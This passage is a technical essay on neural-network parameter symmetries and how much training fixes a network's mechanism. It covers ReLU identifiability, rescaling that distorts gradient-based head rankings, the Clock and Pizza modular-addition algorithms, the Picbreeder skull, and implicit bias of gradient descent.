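The query and key weights affect an attention head's output only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying the query weights by c and the key weights by 1/c leaves this product unchanged. So does changing the basis of the head's internal coordinates, which replaces W_Q with W_Q G and W_K with W_K(G⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix G. Many recent models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which rules out most changes of basis but still allows the scaling.

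Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours some scales over others. But reordering the units or rotating a head's internal coordinates doesn't change that sum, so weight decay penalises all those versions equally.

### What the complete function determines

Suppose we know a ReLU network's output on every possible input. The graph of this function consists of flat pieces joined at folds, where some hidden unit switches on or off. With one input, the unit v · max(0, wx + b) makes a fold at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by v|w|. Rescaling the unit changes neither number, so we can recover the unit from the graph only up to scaling, and we may not be able to tell on which side of the fold it is active.

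In a network with several inputs and layers, the folds also show the order of the layers. A first-layer unit makes a straight fold. A later unit's fold bends where it crosses an earlier unit's fold, because switching on the earlier unit changes the later unit's input.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses this geometry to study fully connected ReLU networks whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two. It proves that every such architecture has an open set of parameter settings that the network's function determines completely, up to reordering and positive scaling. Because the set is open, any setting sufficiently close to one in the set also belongs to it. "Most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem doesn't imply that most parameter settings are identifiable, or that training ends at one that is.

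The number of independent ways to change the function through small parameter changes can be as large as the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one arbitrary scale. A ReLU network with the shape of the earlier XOR network (two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output) and an offset on every unit has 25 parameters and 6 hidden units, so its function can vary in up to 19 independent directions. Each function also has at least 36 equivalent orderings of the hidden units.

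*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) shows that reordering units and positive scaling are the only quasianalytic rules for changing parameters that preserve the function everywhere in parameter space. Quasianalyticity is a strong form of smoothness. The result also covers convolutional and residual networks, in which whole channels take the place of single units.

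Neither theorem excludes extra freedom at particular settings. The following two networks are an example:

max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The two networks agree on every input, because max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s and the three values of s add up to zero. But we can't turn one into the other by reordering the units and scaling them by positive factors. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both networks output 1. In one network, the only active unit depends on x₁, and in the other it depends on x₁ + x₂. A researcher who described what each unit detects would therefore give two different accounts of the same function.

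A small change to the weights would break this coincidence, but other cases survive such changes. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of parameter settings whose functions can each be computed by a continuous range of parameters, even after accounting for scaling. No smaller version of the architecture could compute these functions, so unnecessary units don't explain all of the remaining ambiguity.

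### What the training data determine

Training uses outputs at only a finite number of inputs, and a count of equations and unknowns shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a network has p parameters and must produce m exact output values on each of n inputs. This gives nm equations. Near an exact fit, the set of exact fits has dimension

p − nm,

provided that the outputs vary smoothly with the parameters there and that the equations are independent. Independence means that small parameter changes can adjust each of the nm outputs separately. The earlier model with two weights and one example had a line of exact fits, since 2 − 1 = 1. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Cooper from 2018 for the general observation that the minima of overparameterised networks often have high dimension.

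Fixing the 25-parameter XOR network's output on the four combinations of true and false leaves 25 − 4 = 21 dimensions of exact fits, if the conditions hold. Six of these come from scaling, which doesn't change the function. At a setting where the functions vary in all 19 possible directions, the other 15 change the function at inputs between the four combinations, such as (0.5, 0.3). Those inputs don't matter for logic, but people use image and text networks on inputs outside the training data.

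The formula applies less directly to cross-entropy. Finite logits can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so no exact fit exists if some words never follow a prefix in the training data. If every word follows the prefix with some frequency, an exact fit must match those frequencies. This gives K − 1 equations for K words, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With 50,000 words and a million such prefixes, there would be about 50 billion equations, more than a model with 7 billion parameters could be expected to satisfy. When p − nm is negative, the count gives no evidence of freedom beyond the symmetries, but it doesn't show that the best parameters are unique.

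In the two-weight model, the exact fits lie on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 4, but if we accept a squared error of up to 0.01, the fits form a strip about 0.09 wide around that line. The strip has two dimensions, the same as the whole parameter space. The same happens in any network whose loss varies continuously with its parameters, because if the loss is strictly below the limit, every sufficiently small change to the parameters keeps it there. The set of fits then has dimension p however much data we use. More data can make the set narrower, so it is more useful to measure how far the parameters can move in each direction before the loss exceeds the limit.

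Inactive and duplicate units leave further freedom. If a unit never switches on for any input, we can change its output weight freely. If it stays off only on the training data, the same change preserves the training loss but may alter the output elsewhere. Duplicate units matter more for the meaning of "necessary". In the earlier network with two identical units, each unit output 3 and had an output weight of 1, so z was 6. Output weights of 2 and 0 give the same function:

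| Output weights | Loss with both units | Loss without unit 1 | Loss without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0025 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.0025 | 0.693 | 0.0025 |

If the loss may not exceed 0.01, the first version needs both units, but the second needs only unit 1. The intact networks give the same output for every input, so comparing their outputs cannot reveal this difference.

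It is unclear how common exact duplicates and dead units are in large trained networks. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that all 256 neurons in each of the two layers of a 104,448-parameter transformer had nonzero incoming and output weights. This rules out neurons with no connections, but not duplicates. But approximate duplicates are enough to cause the same problem, because moving output weight from one unit to another that behaves almost identically changes the function only slightly, and the result may still be a fit.

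### Rescaling can produce any gradient ranking

The section on credit showed that multiplying one weight and dividing another can change both weights' gradients without changing the output. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) works out how much this can distort a comparison of whole components.

Take an attention head whose query and key gradients have sizes q and k. If we multiply the query weights by c and divide the key weights by c, the gradients become q/c and kc. A common score for the head combines them as

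S(c) = √(q²/c² + k²c²).

This score is at least √(2qk) and has no upper limit. Suppose head 1 has q = k = 1 and head 2 has q = k = 0.1. Their scores are 1.41 and 0.14, so head 1 seems ten times as important. Rescaling head 2 with c = 20 raises its score to 2.0, above head 1's, without changing either head's output on any input.

Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the components. In the proof, Kim chooses target scores in the desired order, all above the highest of the components' lower limits, and finds a scale for each component that reaches its target. The theorem requires nonzero gradients for both sets of weights and a separate scale for each component. In models where several query heads share one set of key weights, those heads must be rescaled together, so the result applies to the group.

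The choice of scale also affects training, because two versions of a unit that compute the same function can compute different functions after one step of gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises z from 2 to 2.06 if unit A's weights are 2 and 1, but from 2 to 6.77 if they are 20 and 0.1.

Kim tested how much this matters for pruning by rescaling trained models, checking that their predictions stayed the same, and ranking their attention heads again. In 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, a median of one of the three highest-scoring heads remained in the top three after rescaling.

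The effect was largest in ELECTRA, a language model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Kim ranked all its heads by raw gradient size, in the original and in a rescaled version, and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads each time. The two selections differed in only four heads. Accuracy was 50.92 per cent, about chance, after removing the heads chosen from the original version, and 94.84 per cent after removing those chosen from the rescaled one. Removing a given set of heads has the same effect in both versions, so the choice of heads explains the entire gap. The rescaled ranking did better here, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that rescaling generally improves a ranking.

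It is less clear how serious the problem is for an untouched model. Kim's strongest rescalings used factors between 0.125 and 10, but in eight public models, the factors needed to give paired weights equal sizes were between 0.837 and 1.077. Even the mild tests used a wider range, from 0.5 to 2. They changed which heads were pruned, and the accuracy gap reached 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task but stayed below one point on the film reviews. Engineers can introduce larger changes of scale when they compress a model, because some compression methods rescale adjacent layers without changing the function.

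Several scores avoid the problem. The table separates a change of scale from a general change of basis inside a head.

| Measure | Change of scale | Change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a weight's gradient | Changes | Changes |
| A weight times its gradient | Same | Changes |
| Effect of setting one weight to zero | Same | Changes |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to the input | Same | Same |
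| Effect of removing the whole head | Same | Same |

Rescaling doesn't change the product of a weight and its gradient, because one shrinks in proportion as the other grows. For unit A, the product is 2 × (−0.119) = −0.238 for the incoming weight and 1 × (−0.238) = −0.238 for the output weight, and it stays at −0.238 for any scale. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by a change in activation, so rescaling doesn't affect its estimates either.

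Kim proposes three remedies that use gradients. One multiplies the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient. Another gives paired blocks equal sizes before measuring their gradients. The third computes a gradient for the product of the two blocks, which stays the same under any change of basis. With the size-based remedies, or when heads were removed directly, both versions of a model had the same top three heads in all 66 tests. But Kim notes that two versions can agree on which heads to prune and still lose accuracy when those heads are removed.

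### Is the difference between seeds only a rotation?

The equivalent networks described so far are deliberate rewritings of one trained model. McCann claims that separately trained transformers are also nearly equivalent, in that they compute the same function but the coordinates of their residual streams differ by a random rotation.

Rotating the residual stream can leave the network's function exactly unchanged. Every component that writes to the stream must rotate its output, and every component that reads from it must first undo the rotation. The rescaling step must also treat all directions alike, as one common version does once some of its learned factors are merged into neighbouring weights. There is reason to expect such rotations between runs with different seeds, because random initial weights favour no particular direction. Two runs are therefore unlikely to store the same information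 along the same axis.

McCann tested the claim on small networks that read sequences of brackets and on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a weighted sum of a small number of learned directions. An autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than always guessing the average vector would. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best matched the two seeds' activations. With this rotation applied, the autoencoder explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance in Pythia, close to its result on the original seed.

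This is good evidence that a rotation can match much of what separately trained small models store. But explained variance gives most weight to directions with large activations, so features that vary little could still differ between models.

The evidence that the rotation is random, with every rotation equally likely, is weaker. McCann measured its distance from the identity, which makes no change, and found a value within 0.1 per cent of √(2d), the expected value for a random rotation in d dimensions. For d = 512, this is 32. But shifting every coordinate one place along, with the last becoming the first, also gives a distance of exactly 32. McCann also tested whether the rotation's eigenvalues are evenly spread, as they should be for a random rotation, but the shift's eigenvalues are evenly spread too. The shift only reorders the coordinates, so every coordinate in one network would have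 an exact counterpart in the other. The entries of the fitted matrix could distinguish the two cases, because each row of a reordering has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while each row of a random rotation has 512 entries that are typically about 0.04 in size.

Another of McCann's measurements fits poorly with a random rotation. Without any alignment, the autoencoders' decoder directions for two Pythia seeds matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means identical directions. A random direction in 512 dimensions should have a similarity of only about 0.2 with its best match among several thousand others. But the autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, and if so, the match is weak evidence about the Pythia models themselves. McCann rightly warns that this widely used measure can be misleading.

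Removing components from the networks gives more direct evidence against the larger claim, that they compute the same function in different coordinates. The effect of removing a whole attention head doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, so if two networks differed only by a rotation and the order of their heads, removing matching components would change the loss by the same amounts. In the bracket networks, the correlation between these effects across seeds was 0.52 to 0.69, well below the 0.99 McCann had set in advance as the standard for a match. A rotation alone can't explain these failures across seeds unless the heads were matched incorrectly, yet McCann treats the failures as a reason to propose one.

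The choice of models also limits how far the result generalizes. One group of bracket networks shared fixed input and output weights copied from the first seed, although the Pythia models shared none. Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards, and McCann says the remaining test is on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### What could be necessary instead of a weight

Setting a weight to zero can have a different effect after a change of basis, even if the change preserves the function the head computes. Suppose an attention head has the query vector (1, 0) and the key vector (1, 0), so their score is 1. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and the score is still 1. Setting the weight that produces the first query number to zero lowers the score to 0 in the original version but only to 0.5 in the rotated one.

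This applies even to the super weight whose removal destroys Llama-7B's ability to generate text. The model's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and its rescaling step permits rotation. A suitable rotation would spread the super weight evenly over all the coordinates, as 4,096 weights each 1/64 of its size. Setting one of these to zero would remove only 1/4,096 of the original signal, so the model would presumably keep working. Llama-7B needs a strong signal in a certain direction, but the signal doesn't have to come from a single weight. Ordinary training concentrated it in one, perhaps because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which makes its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. That concentration may be informative about training, but it doesn't make the weight a unit of the computation.

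We therefore can't call an individual weight necessary for what a network computes. A better candidate would have to stay the same across all parameter settings that compute the same function. For an attention head, the product W_Q W_Kᵀ stays the same under changes of scale and basis, as does the corresponding product for the information the head copies. Researchers who describe circuits in transformers already use these products. Parameter decomposition goes further and looks for parts of the parameter vector that may each combine pieces of many weights.

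Whole heads and neurons are safer to analyze than individual weights, but duplicates cause problems for them too. In the network with two identical units, the output weights can be 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. This choice changes how necessary each unit is, but not their total contribution of 6 to z. The best candidate for what is necessary here is that total, together with the condition that switches it on, and neither belongs to a particular unit.

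Such a candidate would still be necessary only for computing one function. Most of the fits in the XOR example compute different functions that agree on the four training inputs, and no change of scale, order or basis turns one into another. Anything necessary for the task would have to be present in all the fits.

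## Different mechanisms in separately trained networks

Rescaling or reordering a network's units leaves its function unchanged. Retraining it from different random weights can change much more, perhaps even the procedure it uses. If two different procedures fit the same task, neither is necessary for it, so step 3 of the argument from training to mechanism is false for mechanisms as well as for individual weights.

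Two networks are real alternatives only if they meet three conditions. They must have the same architecture, because "necessary for the task" refers to the fits of one architecture. Both must count as fits under the same tolerance. They must also differ in a way that no symmetry removes. Comparing their outputs on the training data can't establish such a difference, because two representations can be equivalent on the observed data and still disagree under intervention (*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, 2025). Researchers therefore need to change something inside both networks and compare the effects, or test both on new kinds of input.

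### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known candidate comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 = 3. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two procedures found in small transformers trained to add modulo 59. Both procedures place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers instead of 59, the number n sits at an angle of 30n degrees, so 2 is at 60 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, 0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, at (0, 1).

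The Clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

(x_a x_b − y_a y_b, x_a y_b + y_a x_b).

For 2 and 3 this gives (−0.866, 0.5), which is at 150 degrees, the position of 5. The network scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of this point with the answer's position. The answer 5 scores 1, and its neighbours, 4 and 6, score 0.866.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. The points for 2 and 3 average to (0.25, 0.933), which lies inside the circle, 0.966 from the centre. Its angle is 75 degrees, half the 150 degrees of the right answer, 5. The next layer doubles the angle and keeps the length, so 5 scores 0.966, while 4 and 6 each score 0.837. Doubling also works for sums that wrap round. The average of 11 and 6 is at 255 degrees, and twice that is 510 degrees, which is equivalent to 150 degrees. All pairs that add up to 5 therefore have averages on one line through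 the centre, inside two opposite slices of the pizza.

If k is the number of times the numbers wind round the circle, p is the modulus and w = 2πk/p, the logits for answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the length of the average, so the Pizza is less certain about numbers that are far apart on the circle.

| Sum | Length of the average | Clock's lead for 5 over 4 and 6 | Pizza's lead for 5 over 4 and 6 |
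|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 0.966 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| 1 + 4 | 0.707 | 0.134 | 0.095 |
| 12 + 5 | 0.259 | 0.134 | 0.035 |

The Pizza fails completely when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. A circle of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but the average of two numbers 29 apart is only 0.027 of the radius from the centre. A second circle, on which the numbers go round twice, solves this because the average of the same two numbers is then 0.999 of the radius from the centre. The trained networks use several circles at once.

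The two procedures need different operations. The Clock multiplies its inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies information by a weight that depends on the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ReLUs can compute one, since |s| = max(0, s) + max(0, −s). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. For the average of 2 and 3, this approximation gives a horizontal coordinate of −0.683, and the same calculation with the axes turned 45 degrees gives a vertical coordinate of 0.354. That point is at about 153 degrees, so 5 is still the nearest number. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this in their trained network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that they confirmed the doubling step by listing the layer's outputs for every input, which shows what the layer computes but not how it does so.

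### Measuring which procedure a network uses

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with standard attention and one whose attention weights they held constant. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two numbers' embeddings. The Pizza uses only the average of the embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the similarity is 1. In an ideal Clock, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 0.994 and the standard one 0.334.

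The second measure, distance irrelevance, is how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of how much it varies among all pairs. In an ideal Pizza the logit depends only on the difference, so the measure is zero. An ideal Clock gives every right answer the same logit, so any variation in a trained Clock comes from something else, and the measure should be high. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

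They also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza predicts, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. The two formulas are so similar that the Clock's would explain about 80 per cent of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the gap is about as wide as it could be.

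To test what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. If M is a head's normal table of attention weights and J is a table of ones, the mixed head uses αM + (1 − α)J, where α is the attention rate. One-layer networks mostly learned Pizzas at low rates and Clocks at high rates, with a sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

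Zhong and colleagues analysed only the networks with nearly perfect circles in their embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the study did not explain how these worked. The Clock and the Pizza may therefore be only the two easiest to recognise among the mechanisms that can perform modular addition.

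The clearest Clock and the clearest Pizza came from networks with different kinds of attention, which matters for the condition about architecture. But a standard one-layer network can reproduce constant attention exactly. If its query weights are all zero, every position gets the same comparison score and therefore the same attention weight, and later weights can absorb any difference in scale. The standard architecture can therefore implement every constant-attention Pizza, even if training seldom finds it there. If the standard network really uses a Clock, that architecture can implement at least two mechanisms for this task.

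### Are the Clock and the Pizza one solution?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that standard networks use a Clock at all. They trained hundreds of networks and looked at the first layer after attention. The total input to most neurons there, before the nonlinear function, was close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are phases, the angles at which the neuron responds most strongly to each number. If the two phases are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

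(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The brackets contain twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average. All neurons with the same w and equal phases therefore depend on a and b only through that average, and their joint activity forms a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons' activity preserves the positions of both numbers and forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities under their assumptions, which rule out a Clock in this layer.

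Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the networks' activity formed a disc with both kinds of attention. In the two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released, the supposed Clock and the Pizza, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance within the groups of neurons examined. The activity formed a torus only in networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding or averaging them. Tests that count holes in the shape of the activity gave the same result across 100 seeds for each design. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all the networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle through different intermediate shapes, and that the disc is a flattened torus.

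The finding about the first layer is strong evidence against an ideal Clock, in which attention finishes adding the angles before that layer. It is weaker evidence that the networks all use a single procedure. The map from a torus to a circle is modular addition written in coordinates, so any correct network that places its numbers on circles computes it. Computing the same map therefore doesn't show that the networks take the same steps.

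Some of their own measurements also separate the two designs, standard and constant attention. They measured the distance between distributions, which is zero when the distributions match. The distance between the two designs was only 0.034 for the location of each neuron's strongest response, but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which they describe in their table as a very strong difference. However, neither of the older measures separated every pair of networks. They also report that some first-layer neurons in standard networks have an additional term that depends on a + b, and they describe attention in those networks as a weak nonlinearity. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract from the same group, likewise reports Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later, in both designs.

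The remaining disagreement is whether the standard network relies on the small part of its activity outside the disc. A direction can carry only 1 per cent of the variance and still decide the answer. A researcher could fix each head's attention weights at their average over all inputs, which stops attention from multiplying but keeps any constant signal. If the standard network still added correctly, it would be using a Pizza algorithm. If it failed, attention would be doing part of the addition. As a second test, the researcher could delete everything outside the disc from the first layer's input. The single-circle experiment is already evidence for a real difference, because the two networks failed on different pairs of numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the shapes of the networks' activity, and a shared shape doesn't explain those different failures.

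### One skull, two networks

In modular addition, both candidates came from gradient descent, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a network trained by gradient descent with one that people bred. The bred network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. A small network produced each image by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and occasionally added units and connections. Visitors chose whatever images interested them, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

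Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two images look identical. The networks take only pixel positions as input, so each image shows its network's whole behaviour, and no new input within the frame can distinguish the two networks.

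The two networks differ greatly inside. Each neuron's activity over all pixels can be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, these images show left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output layer. Changing a single weight of the evolved network could open the mouth or close one eye, whereas changing a weight of the trained network distorted the image in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these changes to illustrate but released the full set.

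They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides separately even though they follow the same pattern, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The comparison meets the condition about architecture and, as far as anyone can see in the images, the condition about loss. It shows that this architecture can fit the skull with the two sides sharing much of their computation, and that gradient descent reached a different fit. Drawing the skull therefore requires neither this sharing nor the patchwork that training produced.

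The evolved network may look tidier only because of the coordinates, and a rotation might reveal symmetric features in the trained network too. Kumar and colleagues tried a different basis, and also moved all the weights together in random directions. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained network's did not. This is better evidence than the changes to single weights, though the effect of moving weights in random directions still depends on how each network scales them. Comparing a layer's activations at mirror-image pixels would avoid both problems, because activations that are the same at both pixels remain the same after any rotation or rescaling. The skull is slightly lopsided, so even the evolved network has to keep some information about which side a pixel is on, and the networks would differ in how much they keep.

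The example may also be unrepresentative. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, note that people selected the Picbreeder images, which limits the evidence they provide. A small, orderly network can draw the skull because such a network produced it in the first place. The trained network was trained on only that one skull, with no examples of a mouth opening or an eye closing. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the two sides or just add more fragments.

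Later experiments suggest that the result depends on the wiring and the loss. Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's wiring, drew new random values for the other weights and trained them. The network developed some symmetric features but never reached the evolved solution. They also took a densely connected network, removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and trained the rest further. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. Pruning to the same size with three standard methods did not have this effect on the features. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including two members of the original team, kept gradient descent but changed the loss. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations and added a penalty when the activations were hard to compress. The first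 network then drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinarily trained network, but its internal activity was visibly more regular. Gradient descent can therefore reach fits of this kind under some conditions.

How much the difference matters is less certain. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains both kinds of network further on variations of their images, such as a skull with its mouth opening and closing. But four of its five sets of images came from changing one weight of the evolved network, so that network can learn each of these sets by adjusting a single weight, which gives it a large advantage. The fifth set is a control with a variation that doesn't suit the evolved network.

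Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Such errors could come from two separate adding procedures or from one procedure that certain words disrupt, and only interventions could distinguish the two.

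### Variation among recurrent networks

One skull or one pair of transformers can't show how much training outcomes vary in general. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 for each condition they compared. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and updates a hidden state:

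h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b).

Each network learned to store binary values, compare two values across a delay, generate a sine wave, or track a position from a series of movements. All the networks for a given task trained until their error fell below the same threshold, and then for three more passes through the data.

Huang and Rajan call the variation among such fits "solution degeneracy" and measured it in three ways. For behaviour, they tested the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training. For dynamics, they compared the structure of the paths the hidden states follow over time, rather than the paths' exact positions. For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weights, allowing for any reordering of the units.

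| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Wider network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The dynamics of separately trained networks became more alike on harder tasks, which had more input and output channels, longer delays or additional goals. Harder tasks leave fewer ways to succeed, which would explain the similarity. Similarly, when Méloux and colleagues trained a small network on several logic gates, the number of explanations per gate fell.

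In feature learning, training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying mostly on the random ones it started with. Huang and Rajan strengthened feature learning by scaling down the networks' output. The networks developed more similar dynamics, but their weights moved further from their starting points and ended further apart from each other.

Some of the distance between the networks' weights may come from sign changes that don't affect what the networks compute. Since tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), reversing the sign of a unit's offset and of every weight into and out of the unit leaves the network's function unchanged. If one unit affects another through a weight of 0.5, reversing one of the two units turns that weight into −0.5. A distance measure that corrects only for the order of the units still includes these sign changes. Sign reversal can't explain why the measured variation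 depends on the task, but it does make a large distance between weights weak evidence of different mechanisms.

The result for width is surprising given the earlier counts of circuits. Wider networks have more spare parameters and more possible fits, yet the wider networks in this comparison ended up more alike. The comparison held the strength of feature learning constant, because widening a network usually weakens feature learning. Having more possible fits therefore doesn't necessarily make the fits that training reaches more varied.

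### Seeds that disagree on new inputs

Language models gave an early example of networks that perform alike on familiar kinds of data but differently on others. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the pretrained model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random seed. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

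No symmetry could produce that range, so the copies computed different functions. They may still have used similar mechanisms. For example, every copy might combine a rule about shared words with a rule about who did what, with the seed affecting only how strongly each rule counts. A small change in that balance could reverse the answer on swapped sentences while barely affecting ordinary ones. To tell whether the copies differ only in this balance or follow different procedures, researchers would have to find the two rules inside several copies and alter them.

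All 100 copies also shared the same pretraining. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers from scratch on artificial tasks and tested them on sequences longer than those in training. For some tasks and model sizes, the results across seeds formed two clusters, with some runs handling the longer sequences well and others failing. Two clusters are stronger evidence of distinct procedures than a continuous range would be, but they don't prove that the procedures differ, because a small error repeated at every step can also turn success into failure.

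### What separately trained networks share

Other comparisons of seeds have found a good deal of agreement. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, analysed four training runs of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The runs had different starting weights and data orders. For each head and each word in context, they computed a susceptibility, which measures how the model's overall loss and its loss on that word vary together when only that head's weights are changed slightly at random. A negative value suggests that the head supports the word, and a positive value suggests that the head suppresses it. They then used a standard dimension-reduction method to map the words in context by their 16 susceptibilities, one for each head.

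The maps from the four seeds had very similar overall shapes and developed similarly during training. Text of the same type, such as word endings, numerals or repeated phrases, occupied the same regions in each map. Earlier work on these four models had also used susceptibilities to identify the heads of an induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, in all four.

The maps' shared long, thin shape is less informative than the shared order of the word types within them. In the main model, a single direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variance at the end of training, and any four models with such a dominant direction would produce long, thin maps. That direction mostly reflects whether the heads on average support or suppress a word, whereas the order of the word types depends on how the effects differ from head to head. Even so, the comparison was largely visual, the models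 were tiny, and two models can group words in the same way while computing their predictions differently.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared a larger set of runs, 50 in all, of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. It found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlying runs. McCann's autoencoders explained most of the variance in another seed's activations after a rotation, which is further evidence that small models store much the same information.

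How much agreement researchers find between networks depends on how abstractly they describe them. If the description covers only outputs on the training data, all networks that fit the data agree almost by definition. The map from a torus to a circle is a description almost as easy to satisfy. Agreement is informative when the networks could have differed, and so far it is clearest in what they represent and in the broad organisation of their activity. It is weaker in which components perform the computation, and the disputes over addition and the skull are about how the components combine what they represent. Networks that closely agree internally can still behave differently outside the training task. When Huang and Rajan strengthened feature learning, the networks' dynamics became more alike on the training task, but their responses to longer sequences became less alike.

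## Which fit gradient training selects

Even when many fits have the same loss, a training method tends to reach some rather than others. This tendency is called its implicit bias. In simple models we can work out exactly which fit the bias selects. It is often not the one with the fewest parts, and it depends on the optimiser, the starting weights and even the units of the inputs. A defender of the argument from training to mechanism could accept that a task has many fits if gradient descent reliably ended at the leanest one, with no part that another could replace, because whatever it built would then be close to what the task needs.

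### Two weights and one equation

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and one training example whose inputs are 2 and 1 and whose correct answer is 1. An exact fit must satisfy 2a + b = 1. Either weight alone is enough, because (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy the equation.

Training starts with both weights at zero and minimizes the squared error r², where r = 2a + b − 1. The gradient is 4r for a and 2r for b, so gradient descent always moves a twice as far as b and stops at (0.4, 0.2). This is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent from the origin finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares in every least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations.

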